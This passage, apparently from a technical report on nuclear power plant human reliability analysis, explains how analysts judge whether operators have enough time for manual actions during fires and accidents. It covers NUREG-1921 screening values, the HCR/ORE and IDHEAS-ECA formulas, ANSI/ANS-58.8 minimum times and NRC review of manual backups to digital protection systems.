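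A margin of six minutes plus a third of the base time would be 7.5, 9, 14 and 17 minutes for the four jobs, close to the panel's figures. Doubling the base time would add 4.5, 9, 24 and 32 minutes. Four hypothetical cases are too few to justify a new formula, especially since the experts did not count the same delays in every case. But the cases suggest that doubling allows too little time for the shortest jobs.

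The NRC recognized this problem in 2005 when it suggested adding a minimum of, for example, 10 minutes to jobs that take less than 5. If the minimum applied only to those jobs, a 4-minute job would need 14 minutes, while a 6-minute job would need only double its time, or 12 minutes. A better rule would require the longer of double the demonstrated time and the demonstrated time plus 10 minutes. The 4.5-minute relief-valve job would then need 14.5 minutes, more than the 12 or 13 minutes in total that four of the six experts gave.

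There is less evidence about long jobs. The panel expected manual actions during fires to matter mainly in the first hour, so it did not consider a 4-hour job. In a job that long, some steps are likely to go faster than expected and others slower, so unrelated delays partly cancel out. Suppose the job has 60 steps of four minutes each, and the time for each step varies independently with a standard deviation of two minutes. The standard deviation of the total is then

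2 × √60 ≈ 15 minutes

If smoke or an inexperienced crew adds two minutes to every step of a 60-step job, the job takes two hours longer. An analyst choosing a time margin for a long job therefore needs to consider whether one cause could slow down most of the work.

A long deadline also gives the plant time to bring in more people. NEI pointed out that some actions are not needed until many hours after a fire starts, by which time staff called in under the emergency plan could have arrived. The NRC changed its guidance to let plants count on these staff, but a plant that does so should justify it.

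## Calculating the probability of running out of time

A reviewer can use a required time margin to decide whether to accept an action, but a PRA needs the probability that operators run out of time. For an action that has passed the feasibility test, analysts can estimate this probability with a fixed screening value, a flowchart, or a formula for how response times vary. The rougher methods give deliberately high HEPs, so analysts usually use the finer ones only for actions that matter to the plant's overall risk.

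### Screening values

In NUREG-1921, the NRC and EPRI base the screening value on how soon the plant needs the action and how much the fire changes it:

| Action | Within about an hour of the fire's start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the non-fire PRA, and the fire changes little | 10 times the non-fire HEP | The non-fire HEP |
| Already in the non-fire PRA, but the fire causes false signals or equipment movements in one safety train | 0.1 or 10 times the non-fire HEP, whichever is higher | 0.1 or 10 times the non-fire HEP, whichever is lower |
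| New, or greatly changed by the fire | 1.0 | 0.1 or 10 times the non-fire HEP, whichever is lower |

Suppose an action has a non-fire HEP of 0.002. If the plant needs it 50 minutes into a fire, its screening value is 0.02, 0.1 or 1.0, depending on the row. At 80 minutes the value is 0.002 in the first row and 0.02 in the other two.

The NRC and EPRI chose an hour because crews should have finished most urgent actions by then, and most plants can have extra staff on site. For the later values, they also assume that the fire is out, the crew understands the damage, and there is plenty of time for the action.

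Within the first hour, spare time does not affect the screening value. Pulling the relief-valve fuses has a time margin of 122%, but as a new fire action it is assigned a value of 1.0, the same as an action nobody could finish. The NRC and EPRI acknowledge that the screening values are not based directly on data. They reflect analysts' experience with earlier risk assessments and err on the high side.

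### The scoping flowcharts

The flowcharts in section 5.2 of NUREG-1921 take spare time into account. Before using them, an analyst must confirm that operators have procedures and training for the action and can reach the equipment and tools. Separate charts cover actions inside the control room, actions outside it, actions after command of the plant has moved elsewhere, and recovery from a mistake caused by a false reading.

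The relief-valve fuses belong on the chart for actions outside the control room. With a few assumptions about the fire, the path through it is as follows:

1. The fire is still burning when the cue appears, because the fire is the cue.
2. The operator can reach the cabinet, which is not near the fire.
3. The time available is 20 minutes, which is less than the chart's dividing line of 30.
4. The job is simple, because one person can do it with a clear procedure.
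5. There is no smoke around the cabinet.

This path ends at a small table of HEPs. The last column shows what each band means for a job with 20 minutes available:

| Time margin | HEP | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0.1 | Up to 10 minutes |
| 50 to 99% | 0.5 | Between 10 and about 13 minutes |
| Below 50% | 1.0 | More than about 13 minutes |

At nine minutes, the job has a human error probability (HEP) of 0.1. If it took 11 minutes, the time margin would fall to 82% and the HEP would rise to 0.5. If it took 14 minutes, the margin would fall to 43% and the HEP would rise to 1.0, even though the operator would still finish six minutes early.

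Changing where the delay ends can also move the action into a different band. Suppose the operator loses three minutes looking for the cabinet key, which leaves eight minutes to spare wherever the delay ends. If the five minutes spent finding the fire count as time required, the margin is (20 − 12) / 12, or 67%, and the HEP is 0.5. If they count as delay, the margin is (15 − 7) / 7, or 114%, and the HEP stays at 0.1.

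The thresholds differ under other conditions. In light smoke, the fuse job would get a probability of 0.2 if the margin were at least 100%, or 0.4 if the operator needed breathing apparatus. Any smaller margin would give 1.0. Crossing the 30-minute dividing line also changes the probability. With no smoke, a simple 15-minute job gets 0.1 if 30 minutes are available but 0.02 if 31 are.

Analysts normally assume that a fire burns for 70 minutes, because suppression records imply that fewer than 1% of fires last longer. If the cue for a task like the fuse task came after 70 minutes, the HEP would be 0.01 instead of 0.1. But the same records imply that 18% of turbine-generator fires and 47% of high-energy electrical faults are still burning at 70 minutes, so analysts always assume that fires of these types are continuing.

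The cooling-water job counts as complex because several people have to coordinate their work. It takes 24 minutes. With no smoke, the probability of running out of time would be 0.1 if 48 minutes were available, which is twice the time required, and 0.5 if 47 minutes were available.

These jumps result from dividing a continuous quantity into three bands. Within the top band, more time does not change the HEP, so Wolf Creek's margin of 476% is given no more credit than a margin of 100%. The scoping values also have no direct basis in data, and the NRC and EPRI warn against reading more than one significant digit into them.

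### A formula for slow decisions

EPRI's HCR/ORE method (human cognitive reliability/operator reliability experiments) replaces the bands with a curve, which gives the probability that a crew would make the right decision too late.

The analyst first works out how long the crew can take to decide:

Tw = Tsw − Tdelay − Texe

Let T be the time a crew takes to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do. Some crews take much longer than the typical crew, but none can take less than zero minutes, so the method assumes that T has a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of T is normally distributed. The mean of that normal distribution is the logarithm of the median response time, T½, and its standard deviation is σ, the "spread".

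A crew is late if T is greater than Tw, which is the same as ln T being greater than ln Tw. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the number of standard deviations between the median crew and the deadline:

z = (ln Tw − ln T½) / σ = ln(Tw / T½) / σ

The probability of being late is the part of the normal distribution beyond that point:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so 20 minutes for a five-minute decision gives the same result as 40 minutes for a ten-minute one.

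The NRC and EPRI work through an example in which a fire closes a valve that supplies water to several injection pumps. An alarm sounds at once, and someone has to reopen the valve within 30 minutes. In the simulator, the crew took five minutes to respond. Nobody looked at the alarm for the first four minutes because the crew was sending out the fire brigade and following the emergency procedure. An operator then needs five minutes to walk to the valve and up to five more to open it.

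Tw = 30 − 0 − 10 = 20 minutes

With a spread of 0.57, the average for this kind of response at a pressurized-water reactor, the result is

P(late) = 1 − Φ[ln(20 / 5) / 0.57] = 1 − Φ(2.43) ≈ 0.0075

The whole response takes 15 of the 30 minutes, a margin of exactly 100%, so the scoping chart would give 0.1. If the valve took one more minute to open, the scoping value would jump to 0.5, while the HCR/ORE result would rise only from 0.0075 to 0.0096. The scoping value is higher partly because it covers every way of failing, whereas the HCR/ORE formula covers only slow decisions.

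Larger timing changes also have a large effect on the calculated probability. Under Appendix B of NUREG-1921, analysts add ten minutes to the execution time of a job outside the control room if they do not know how the fire would affect the route. That would leave ten minutes for the decision and raise the probability to 0.11. The appendix also estimates a typical delay of about 30 minutes when a crew works through the fire procedure before its emergency procedures. Adding that delay to the valve example would make the action infeasible.

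The spread depends on the type of reactor and on what the cue requires of the crew:

| What the crew has to do | Pressurized-water reactor: average (range) | Boiling-water reactor: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Act as soon as the cue appears | 0.57 (0.26 to 0.88) | 0.70 (0.40 to 1.00) |
| Wait until a reading reaches a set value, then act | 0.38 (0.07 to 0.69) | 0.58 (0.20 to 0.96) |
| Act before a reading reaches a set value | 0.77 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.91) |

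For fire procedures, analysts use the average if interviews confirm that operators follow and trust the procedures. They use the top of the range if it is unclear when or how operators would use the procedures. In the valve example, the top of the range gives a probability of 0.058, and the bottom gives about 1 in 20 million, which is too low to check against experience.

NUREG-1921 labels the ends of its ranges as the 10th and 90th percentiles, but most of these ends are 1.64 standard deviations from the average, which in a normal distribution marks the 5th and 95th percentiles. The pressurized-water figure for acting before a reading reaches a set value comes from one data point, and the NRC and EPRI advise caution in using it.

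The formula also treats the system time window and the execution time as fixed numbers. A delay caused by a locked door, for example, affects the result only if the analyst has added it to the execution time.

When there is plenty of time, the formula gives very low probabilities, such as about 0.00003 for the five-minute decision when 50 minutes are available. But crews can misread a gauge or skip a step however long they have, so EPRI pairs the formula with decision trees for such errors. In one example, a fire disables two of the four gauges showing the water level in the steam generators, and the crew has to work out which readings to believe. The trees give a 0.15 probability of error before any credit for someone catching the mistake. Analysts either add this probability to the HCR/ORE result or use the larger of the two, depending on what they did in the non-fire PRA.

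### Being late and being wrong

The NRC's own method keeps the two kinds of failure apart from the start. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe two probabilities. Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Pc is the probability that people make a mistake even though they have enough time, whether in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams. The action succeeds only if neither happens:

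HEP = 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc)

If the probability of running out of time (Pt) is 0.002 and the probability of a mistake (Pc) is 0.01, the human error probability (HEP) is about 0.012, and most of it comes from mistakes. Giving the crew more time would then prevent few late actions, while a clearer gauge or procedure might lower the HEP substantially. If Pt were 0.2 and Pc stayed at 0.01, shortening the job would lower the HEP more.

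Unlike HCR/ORE, IDHEAS-ECA compares the total time required, including travel and work at the equipment, with the time available. Either time can be a distribution rather than a single number.

In the simplest case, the time available is fixed and the time required has a lognormal distribution. The HCR/ORE calculation then applies, with the time available replacing Tw and the median time required replacing T½. About two-thirds of responses take between 0.76 and 1.32 times the median at a spread of 0.28, and between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median at a spread of 0.5.

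| Time available ÷ median time required | Time margin | Pt at a spread of 0.28 | Pt at a spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 200% | 0.00004 | 0.014 |

An action that barely meets the feasibility criterion therefore fails about half the time if the analyst used the median time required. Half the crews in the harder Halden scenario missed their time limit. In the earlier example, where the median crew needs 19 of the 20 minutes available, about 43% of crews would be late at a spread of 0.28.

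For a given margin, the chance of running out of time is much lower if the analyst tested feasibility with a slow crew's time. If 95% of crews are faster than that crew, a margin of zero means a 5% chance of being late. For this reason, the NRC and EPRI want analysts to use a deliberately long cognition time in the feasibility test but the median in the HCR/ORE formula.

Confusing the median time with the 95th-percentile time can distort the probability of running out of time. Suppose the median is 20 minutes, 5% of crews take more than 32 minutes, and 40 minutes are available. With a spread of 0.28, the correct probability is 0.007. An analyst who entered 32 minutes as the median would get about 0.2, because the calculation would count the slow crews twice.

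If the median time for the relief-valve job is nine minutes, the ratio is 20 / 9, or 2.2. The probability of being late is then about 0.002 if the spread is 0.28 and 0.055 if the spread is 0.5.

The table can also be used to check the 2004 panel's factor of 2. If only failures from lateness are counted, an available time of twice the median meets the NRC's illustrative target of one failure in 100 attempts only if the spread is below about 0.30. At a spread of 0.5, the time available would have to be 3.2 times the median.

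### When the time available varies

When the time available is also uncertain, the analyst calculates the probability of being late for each possible time available and weights it by how likely that time is. For two independent lognormal distributions, this reduces to

Pt = 1 − Φ[ln(median available / median required) / √(σa² + σr²)]

where σa and σr are the spreads of the time available and the time required. With a ratio of 2 and a spread of 0.28 for the time required, Pt is 0.007 if the time available is fixed. If the time available has the same spread, Pt rises to 0.04.

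Sometimes the time available has two very different values instead of a smooth distribution. In the Surry blackout with the steam-driven pump running, it is 16.3 hours with the smaller seal leak and 4.8 hours with the larger. Consider a hypothetical repair that starts when the blackout does and takes a median of four hours, with a spread of 0.28. The crew is almost certain to finish in time with the smaller leak, but has a 26% chance of being late with the larger one. The larger leak occurs in about one blackout in five, so the overall probability of running out of time is about 0.05. An analyst who used the average time available, 14 hours, would calculate a probability of about 4 in a million.

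### Where the spread comes from

The spread of 0.28 matches the IDHEAS-ECA distribution that Xiao and colleagues describe, in which the slowest 5% take more than 1.585 times the median (ln(1.585) / 1.645 ≈ 0.28). It is well below all the HCR/ORE averages, and the choice of spread alone can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

The Halden times suggest a similar figure. For 14 crews, the gap between the fastest and slowest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. Dividing the gap between the logarithms of the fastest and slowest Halden times by 3.4 gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 in the simpler scenario and 0.24 in the harder one. But the crews all faced the same accident on the same simulator, so a PRA that groups different fires under one human failure event would need a wider spread.

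Some evidence also comes from outside the control room. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Performance Time of FLEX Implementation Based on Staffing Level*, studied portable equipment that plants acquired after the Fukushima accident to cope with a long loss of power or cooling. They estimated a spread of 0.179 from 12 recorded times for setting up mobile generators at Korean plants.

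Because 12 times are so few, another estimate used earlier control-room experiments as a starting assumption, which gave a spread of 0.304. That assumption ruled out any spread below 0.26, so this estimate could not have been 0.179 however strongly the new data supported that value. If operators have twice the median time, the probability of running out of time is about 0.00005 with a spread of 0.179 and about 0.011 with a spread of 0.304, which is about 200 times as high.

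Conditions can also change the median time. Kim and colleagues assume that the time a job takes increases linearly as the number of workers falls from the usual team to the minimum. In their example, ten people take 1.2 hours, seven take 1.92 and five take 2.4. If three hours were available and the spread were 0.304, the probability of running out of time would be about 0.001 with ten people, 0.07 with seven and 0.23 with five.

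The evidence for that relationship is limited. Kim and colleagues reanalyzed 15 runs in a Korean firefighting exercise, three for each team size. Teams of two took 22% longer than teams of six to find the fire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer for connecting the hose and putting on gear, which took teams of two 49 seconds and teams of six 21 seconds.

The NRC has been looking for better inputs for this calculation. Of the 27 tables in its IDHEAS database, 20 cover conditions that affect human performance and two cover uncertainty in the time required. The agency also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the part of IDHEAS-ECA that calculates the probability of running out of time. The laboratory asked experts about good practice and pitfalls in estimating the time available and the time required. *Estimating the Contributions to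 Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting guidance, in which analysts start with a basic distribution for the time required and adjust it using research on how accident conditions affect people's speed.

### Whether to trust the tail

Even if the spread is right, the calculated probability depends on the shape of the distribution beyond the slowest recorded crew time. Kim and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted their 12 generator times best, but the difference was too small to distinguish it from a gamma or normal distribution. For the time taken to extinguish fires in Korean apartments, a Weibull distribution fitted best, and the lognormal fitted worse than the normal and gamma.

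The choice of distribution matters more as the time margin grows. When the time available is twice the median, a normal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal gives a probability of running out of time of about 0.002, against 0.007 for the lognormal. At three times the median, it gives about 1 in 100 million, against 4 in 100,000. Even a hundred measurements cannot show which of these last two figures is more accurate.

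In long jobs, the first cue may also come hours before the crew has any reason to act on it. Suppose a crew waits five hours and then takes one hour to connect a generator. If the analyst treats all six hours as the response and applies a spread of 0.28, an estimated 5% of crews take more than 9.5 hours. If the analyst applies the spread only to the one-hour job, the same 5% take more than 6.6 hours, including the wait. Kim and colleagues recommend starting the clock when the crew recognizes that the need for the action has become critical.

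A lognormal distribution also implies that every crew acts eventually. At Robinson, the crew never recognized how serious the excessive cooling was. If 2% of crews would never respond to a cue, an analyst could infer very little about the chance of failure from a calculated Pt of 0.002. The analyst can include that 2% in Pc only after thinking of the reason a crew might miss the cue. The time calculation is therefore most useful for showing that a margin is too small. A very low result mostly shows that lateness is unlikely to be the main problem, and its exact value has little meaning.

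### Whether haste causes errors

Multiplying (1 − Pt) by (1 − Pc) treats lateness and mistakes as independent, but a crew short of time may also make more mistakes. Xiao and colleagues argue that time pressure reduces people's capacity to process information, which can lead to lapses of attention, forgotten steps and poor judgments.

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA includes time pressure and stress among the conditions that can raise Pc, while the older SPAR-H and HEART methods multiply a base probability when time is short. A tight deadline can therefore raise both Pt and Pc without double counting, because Pt covers finishing late and Pc covers mistakes, including those made by hurrying. But the analyst has to judge how severe the pressure is, and Xiao and colleagues criticize IDHEAS-ECA for relying on expert judgments that other analysts may be unable to reproduce.

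Haste also leaves less time to correct mistakes. In an example from NUREG-1921, an operator has to close a valve by hand under high stress. The probability of skipping the step or closing the wrong valve is

(0.0043 + 0.0013) × 5 = 0.028

where 5 is the multiplier for high stress. A later step in the procedure has the crew check the pumps and the flow of water, which gives them a chance to discover the mistake. Allowing for this reduces the probability to 0.0025. Analysts can count the later check only if there is time to go back and close the valve. Without that time, the probability is 11 times higher, even if the operator reached the valve well before the deadline.

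Pressure may also make people faster. The NRC and EPRI point out that operators putting on breathing apparatus in training feel no urgency, so the measured time may be longer than it would be in a fire. If crews speed up as a deadline approaches, a distribution of times from relaxed exercises could overstate Pt. Hurrying might also raise Pc, so measuring crews' speed alone would not show whether they were more reliable.

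### Deciding to leave the control room

These methods are hardest to apply when a fire may force the crew out of the control room. The screening value is 1.0 for the decision to leave and all the actions that follow. After a feasibility assessment and a fuller qualitative analysis, the 2012 guidelines also allow a single value of 0.1 for the whole response if the analyst can justify it. The scoping flowcharts cover the actions after the decision but not the decision, and they give HEPs no lower than 0.04.

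An analyst could use HCR/ORE for the decision to leave the control room, but would usually have to estimate the median decision time by judgment, because plants can rarely reproduce a convincing loss of control in a simulator. The NRC and EPRI suggest considering the top of the range for the spread, because crews are likely to differ greatly in when they leave. If the time available is twice the median decision time, increasing the spread from 0.57 to 0.88 raises the probability of a late decision from 0.11 to 0.22.

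In Supplement 2, the NRC and EPRI give a decision tree for this failure when the fire has cut off the controls but the room is still habitable. Analysts first have to show that the crew has enough time and enough working instruments to recognize the problem. The supplement's examples range from procedures with clear criteria for leaving, to procedures with limited guidance, to those that leave the decision to the crew's judgment. The probabilities are expert estimates, so the tree makes analyses more consistent but is not evidence of how often real crews would delay.

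Analysts use existing methods for actions before the crew leaves the control room. They use the same methods for work outside it, but add an allowance for failures of command and communication, such as people doing steps in the wrong order.

Working backwards from the deadline gives all the spare time to the decision, so the method is safe only if the estimates for the later work are generous. In the earlier pressurized-water example, the crew had ten minutes to decide before starting 50 minutes of work. If 50 minutes were the median time for that work, a crew that decided after ten minutes would finish late about half the time. With a spread of 0.28, a crew that decided after five minutes would still finish late 37% of the time.

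A crew that falls behind on one job is also more likely to fail at the next. If two actions each have an HEP of 0.01 and are independent, the chance of both failing is 0.0001. For what NUREG-1921 calls high dependence, the probability that the second fails after the first has failed is

(1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505

The chance of both failing is then about 0.005, which is 50 times higher. Analysts assume more dependence when the cues come close together or the crew does both jobs in the same place. If the second cue arrives before the crew has finished the first job and nobody else is free, analysts assume that the crew will fail the second job if it fails the first.

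## Relying on people to back up automatic reactor protection

Fire analysts mostly judge manual actions at plants that are already running. Reactor designers compare the time available with the time required much earlier, when they decide which safety functions to automate and which to leave to the control-room crew. They also have to consider what happens if an automatic system fails and the crew has to take over.

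### Deciding what to automate

In 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC considered whether to set a time criterion for deciding which safety actions must be automatic. Existing plants relied on operators for some urgent work. After a pipe break at some pressurized-water reactors, for example, the crew had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to another water source before a storage tank ran out.

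The NRC's *Item B-17* describes a rough 1982 estimate of the benefits of more automation. The analysts assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early part of an accident and once in 1,000 later. Under these assumptions, automating half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones would reduce the public's expected radiation dose by about 3%, at a cost of $72 million across 143 plants. The NRC acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could raise or lower the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100.

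The agency closed the question in 2000 without new requirements. It concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and risk studies of individual plants had dealt with the concern.

### The minimum times in ANSI/ANS-58.8

The American Nuclear Society has a standard on the same question, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its earlier editions set minimum times that must pass in a safety analysis before a designer can credit an operator action. The standard divides the response into three intervals:

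- **Indication** runs from the start of the event to the first sign of it in the control room.
- **Diagnosis** runs from that first sign to the earliest moment at which the analysis can assume that an operator starts to act.
- **Manipulation** is the time spent working the controls, with at least one minute for each separate manipulation.

Suppose the first alarm sounds after 1 minute, the diagnosis interval is 10 minutes (an invented figure), and the operator has to open two valves and start a pump. The earliest time at which the designer can count the job as done is

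1 + 10 + (3 × 1) = 14 minutes

If the plant would exceed a design limit at 12 minutes, the designer cannot credit the action, even if crews routinely finish it in 5. The designer then has to automate the function or change the plant to give crews more time.

According to GlobalSpec, which sells technical standards, an earlier edition describes its intervals as minimum values that the plant design must provide, not as a basis for the times in procedures or training. The standard also allows operators to be given a safety-related action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

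The latest edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed on October 4, 2024. It covers calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements.

Reviewers have questioned where the standard's numbers came from. In 1995 NRC staff proposed endorsing the 1994 edition to settle the question of automation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the agency independently, opposed this because it could not review the standard's technical basis, according to its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). In 2000 the committee still wanted to see the staff's evaluation before any endorsement.

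### Fixed waiting periods

Many European designers use a simpler rule. They commonly assume that operators take no action from the control room for the first 30 minutes after the first clear sign of an accident, and none elsewhere in the plant for longer, often an hour. Automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then, which gives the crew time to work out what has happened, with less pressure to act on a hasty diagnosis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "grace period" for the time a plant can go without action by its staff.

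In 2007, the NRC's interim guidance on digital protection systems allowed plants to credit manual action when software failed, if the plant did not need the protective action for at least the first 30 minutes. The NRC's *DI&C-ISG-05* (2008) also allowed credit for faster actions if the applicant could show through analysis and simulator tests that crews would complete them in time.

### Plants that replaced automatic actions

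Utilities also give operators additional tasks after a plant is built, often to compensate for an equipment problem. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that such changes were increasing and that utilities often made them without properly considering human performance.

At Prairie Island in Minnesota, a test in November 1995 showed that an emergency water intake, designed to survive an earthquake, could not supply the required flow at normal river levels. The plant planned for operators to reduce demand by shutting off cooling water to less important equipment. It assumed they would have at least an hour to do this because a canal would keep supplying water after an earthquake, but the canal was not built to withstand one. The NRC found that the plant had changed its design basis without the necessary approval, and fined it.

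At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the change involved the same kind of pump switchover that had prompted the 1978 question. The NRC had approved a partly automatic version with more than ten manual actions. In March 1996 the plant rewrote its procedures. The new ones gave operators less time, assuming 11.3 minutes for the switchover after a small pipe break. If the new version had ten separate manipulations, the ANSI/ANS-58.8 minimum of one minute for each would leave 1.3 minutes for everything else.

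The NRC found too little evidence that crews could meet the shorter deadline in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' timed exercises left out the extra steps it would require. The analysis also did not account for mistakes that could slow crews down.

The notice lists what the NRC usually examines when a plant wants to credit an operator action. Most of these factors also appear in the fire guidance, such as staff, procedures and access. The NRC also considers how operators would recover from a credible mistake, how long that would take, and how much the action matters to risk. It cited earlier guidance that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection", although plants could sometimes rely on people temporarily while repairing the automatic system.

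Some added tasks raised no safety concern. One plant increased the number of steps needed to start its post-accident sampling system. The NRC agreed that the plant did not need prior approval for the change, because an operator's mistake would have had a negligible effect on the accident and other ways of taking samples remained.

The agency later developed a method for matching the depth of its review to the risk. *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764; Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007) presents the current version. In the original edition, the reviewer of an application that uses risk estimates starts with the risk of the whole plant change, then calculates how important the human action is. The reviewer also considers factors not covered by the estimates before placing the action in a high, medium or low risk group. Actions in the high group get the most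 detailed human factors review. Plants that do not submit risk estimates can use a similar screening process.

### When the protection software fails

A reactor protection system has several redundant channels, so one broken sensor or circuit cannot prevent a shutdown. If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail about once in a million demands. But if both channels run the same software, a hidden defect could disable both at once.

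This is a common-cause failure. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), also called Branch Technical Position 7-19, testing may not reveal the defect beforehand because digital systems, apart from a few simple designs, can fail in too many ways to test them all. An unusual plant condition could trigger a defect that had gone unnoticed for years.

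The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* states that there is not enough experience to estimate the probability of such failures with confidence. The Nuclear Energy Institute had complained that the draft guidance pushed analysts toward assuming a probability of 1 or some other high value. Without a reliable probability, a PRA cannot show how often operators would have to step in, so whether they could do so in time matters more.

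An applicant can deal with a common-cause failure by preventing it, limiting its effects or showing that it does not contribute significantly to risk. One way to limit the effects is with a "diverse" backup, one that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup can be an existing system, a new automatic system or an operator.

If an operator is the backup, the controls and displays must also be diverse. A manual shutdown button is useless if its signal passes through the failed software, so the NRC suggests connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment the failure could affect. NRC policy also calls for independent displays and controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core, though an applicant can propose an equally safe alternative.

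Operators also need a cue that the protection system has failed. Emergency procedures already provide one in many cases, according to an industry white paper on which the NRC (2008) commented. The first step is typically to verify that the reactor has tripped, and if it has not, the next is to trip it by hand. For failures that also disable the normal displays, the white paper recommends a special alarm on separate equipment. NRC staff replied that the white paper had not considered that a display might fail only partly. Partial failure could be harder to recognize because some readings would still look normal.

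### Testing whether the crew is fast enough

The method for checking these actions began in the 2008 interim guidance. The NRC made it an appendix to its Standard Review Plan in 2014, then revised it as Attachment A of the plan's chapter 18, *Human Factors Engineering* (2016). The 2016 version applies to manual actions in general, not only those that back up software. Its four phases are analysis, preliminary validation, a full simulator test and long-term monitoring.

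Analysts estimate how much time operators have by analyzing how the plant responds. For common-cause failures, they can use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. The deadline is usually earlier than core damage because the plant has to stay within radiation release limits and keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact. In accidents, the containment also has to stay intact.

To estimate the time required, the analyst breaks the response into small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump. The analyst can time these tasks using interviews, mock-ups, computer models or experience with similar work. ANSI/ANS-58.8 is an acceptable way to divide up the response, but the NRC warns that its time intervals were based on older analog controls and may be wrong for digital ones.

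The plant then adds a time margin. One acceptable choice is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. Suppose a job takes 12 minutes and the crew has 20. Closing the wrong valve would cost 2 minutes and opening the wrong procedure would cost 6. The margin is 6 minutes, because the method allows for only one mistake:

12 + 6 = 18 minutes

The job passes with 2 minutes left. Under the 2004 fire panel's factor of 2, it would need 24 minutes and would fail. The single-error method has a clearer rationale than doubling the time, but it works only if the analyst has thought of the slowest plausible mistake. It also does not allow for two mistakes in the same response.

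In the preliminary validation, people who did not do the original analysis check the estimate. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, they use at least two methods, and NRC staff review the action more closely. The 2007 rule used 30 minutes differently, and an action that takes 25 minutes and has a deadline at 50 would have passed it. That action would now get the closer review because it has only 25 minutes to spare. The NRC sets no time after which it automatically accepts an action.

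The main test takes place in a simulator that reproduces the plant's own control room. While the fire guidance relies on one randomly chosen crew for a demonstration, this test includes every operating crew at an existing plant. The results have to meet two conditions:

- The crews' average time is no longer than the estimated time required.
- Each crew's time, plus the margin, is less than the time available.

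In the 12-minute example, suppose five crews take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 16 minutes. The average is 11.6 minutes, which meets the first condition. But the slowest crew's total is 16 + 6 = 22 minutes, so the action fails the second condition even though every crew finishes within 20 minutes.

The industry white paper proposed testing fewer crews if their results were consistent enough to give 95% confidence in the average. It also left the margin out of the comparison for individual crews. The average can be acceptable even when one crew is dangerously slow, so testing every crew provides better protection. However, a single run per crew does not show how much each crew's performance varies from run to run.

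After approval, the plant monitors whether operators keep the necessary skills and whether changes to equipment or procedures affect the timing. It does not have to repeat the full simulator test periodically. If crews cannot meet the deadline, diverse automation "is required" under the 2008 guidance, while the 2016 version only directs applicants to consider automation.

### Whether a fixed period is better

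A rule that gives no credit for operator actions in the first 30 minutes applies equally to easy and hard actions. Stopping a pump in response to a clear alarm may take a minute, while finding the cause of several conflicting readings may take half an hour. The rule can force a designer to automate the easy action. More automation adds its own risks, because faulty software can start equipment when it isn't needed.

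The white paper gave examples of operator actions that regulators had already accepted with deadlines shorter than 30 minutes, such as stopping the reactor coolant pumps within 15 minutes after certain losses of cooling, and shutting down the reactor by hand within 15 minutes in some events where the automatic system had failed. These examples show that a universal 30-minute rule would conflict with existing practice. They are weaker evidence that crews reliably meet the deadlines, because the white paper did not report how long crews took. The NRC staff asked whether the 15 minutes started with the event or with the alarm, and whether the figure was the least time operators needed or the most they could take.

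The best argument for a fixed period is that it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how fast operators can think. The white paper shows how much such an estimate can change the result. It proposed that if operators had at least two separate alarms and clear training, diagnosis would take no longer than one manipulation, or one minute. It also counted opening two valves and starting a pump as one manipulation if all the controls were on the same screen. Under those assumptions, the earlier 14-minute example becomes

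1 + 1 + 1 = 3 minutes

NRC staff called near-instant diagnosis unrealistic because an accident combined with a software failure would set off a cascade of alarms. In a demonstration, the injection-system job took three times as long as estimated, which supports their caution.

However, the crew may not notice the problem within a fixed period. During the Robinson fire, operators took 39 minutes to find a closed cooling valve and 46 minutes to discover that an automatic switch had failed. A 30-minute rule would have allowed credit for both actions before the crew knew that either was needed.

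Fixed periods are most useful early in a design, before procedures are finished or a simulator is available. Once a plant can time its own crews, those measurements are better evidence than a general rule, as long as the simulator reproduces the failure and the test includes the time crews need to recognize it. The NRC now combines the two by allowing short deadlines but requiring more evidence when there is less than 30 minutes to spare.

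### Newer reactors and rules

Many newer reactors rely less on operators acting quickly. Westinghouse designed its AP1000, for example, to cool itself for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action, using gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas. With that much time, operators are more likely to fail by misreading the plant's condition or switching off a working system than by acting too late. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) describes how, under the NRC's design review process, designers identify the most important human actions, then design the plant to make errors less likely and to help staff detect and correct any that occur.

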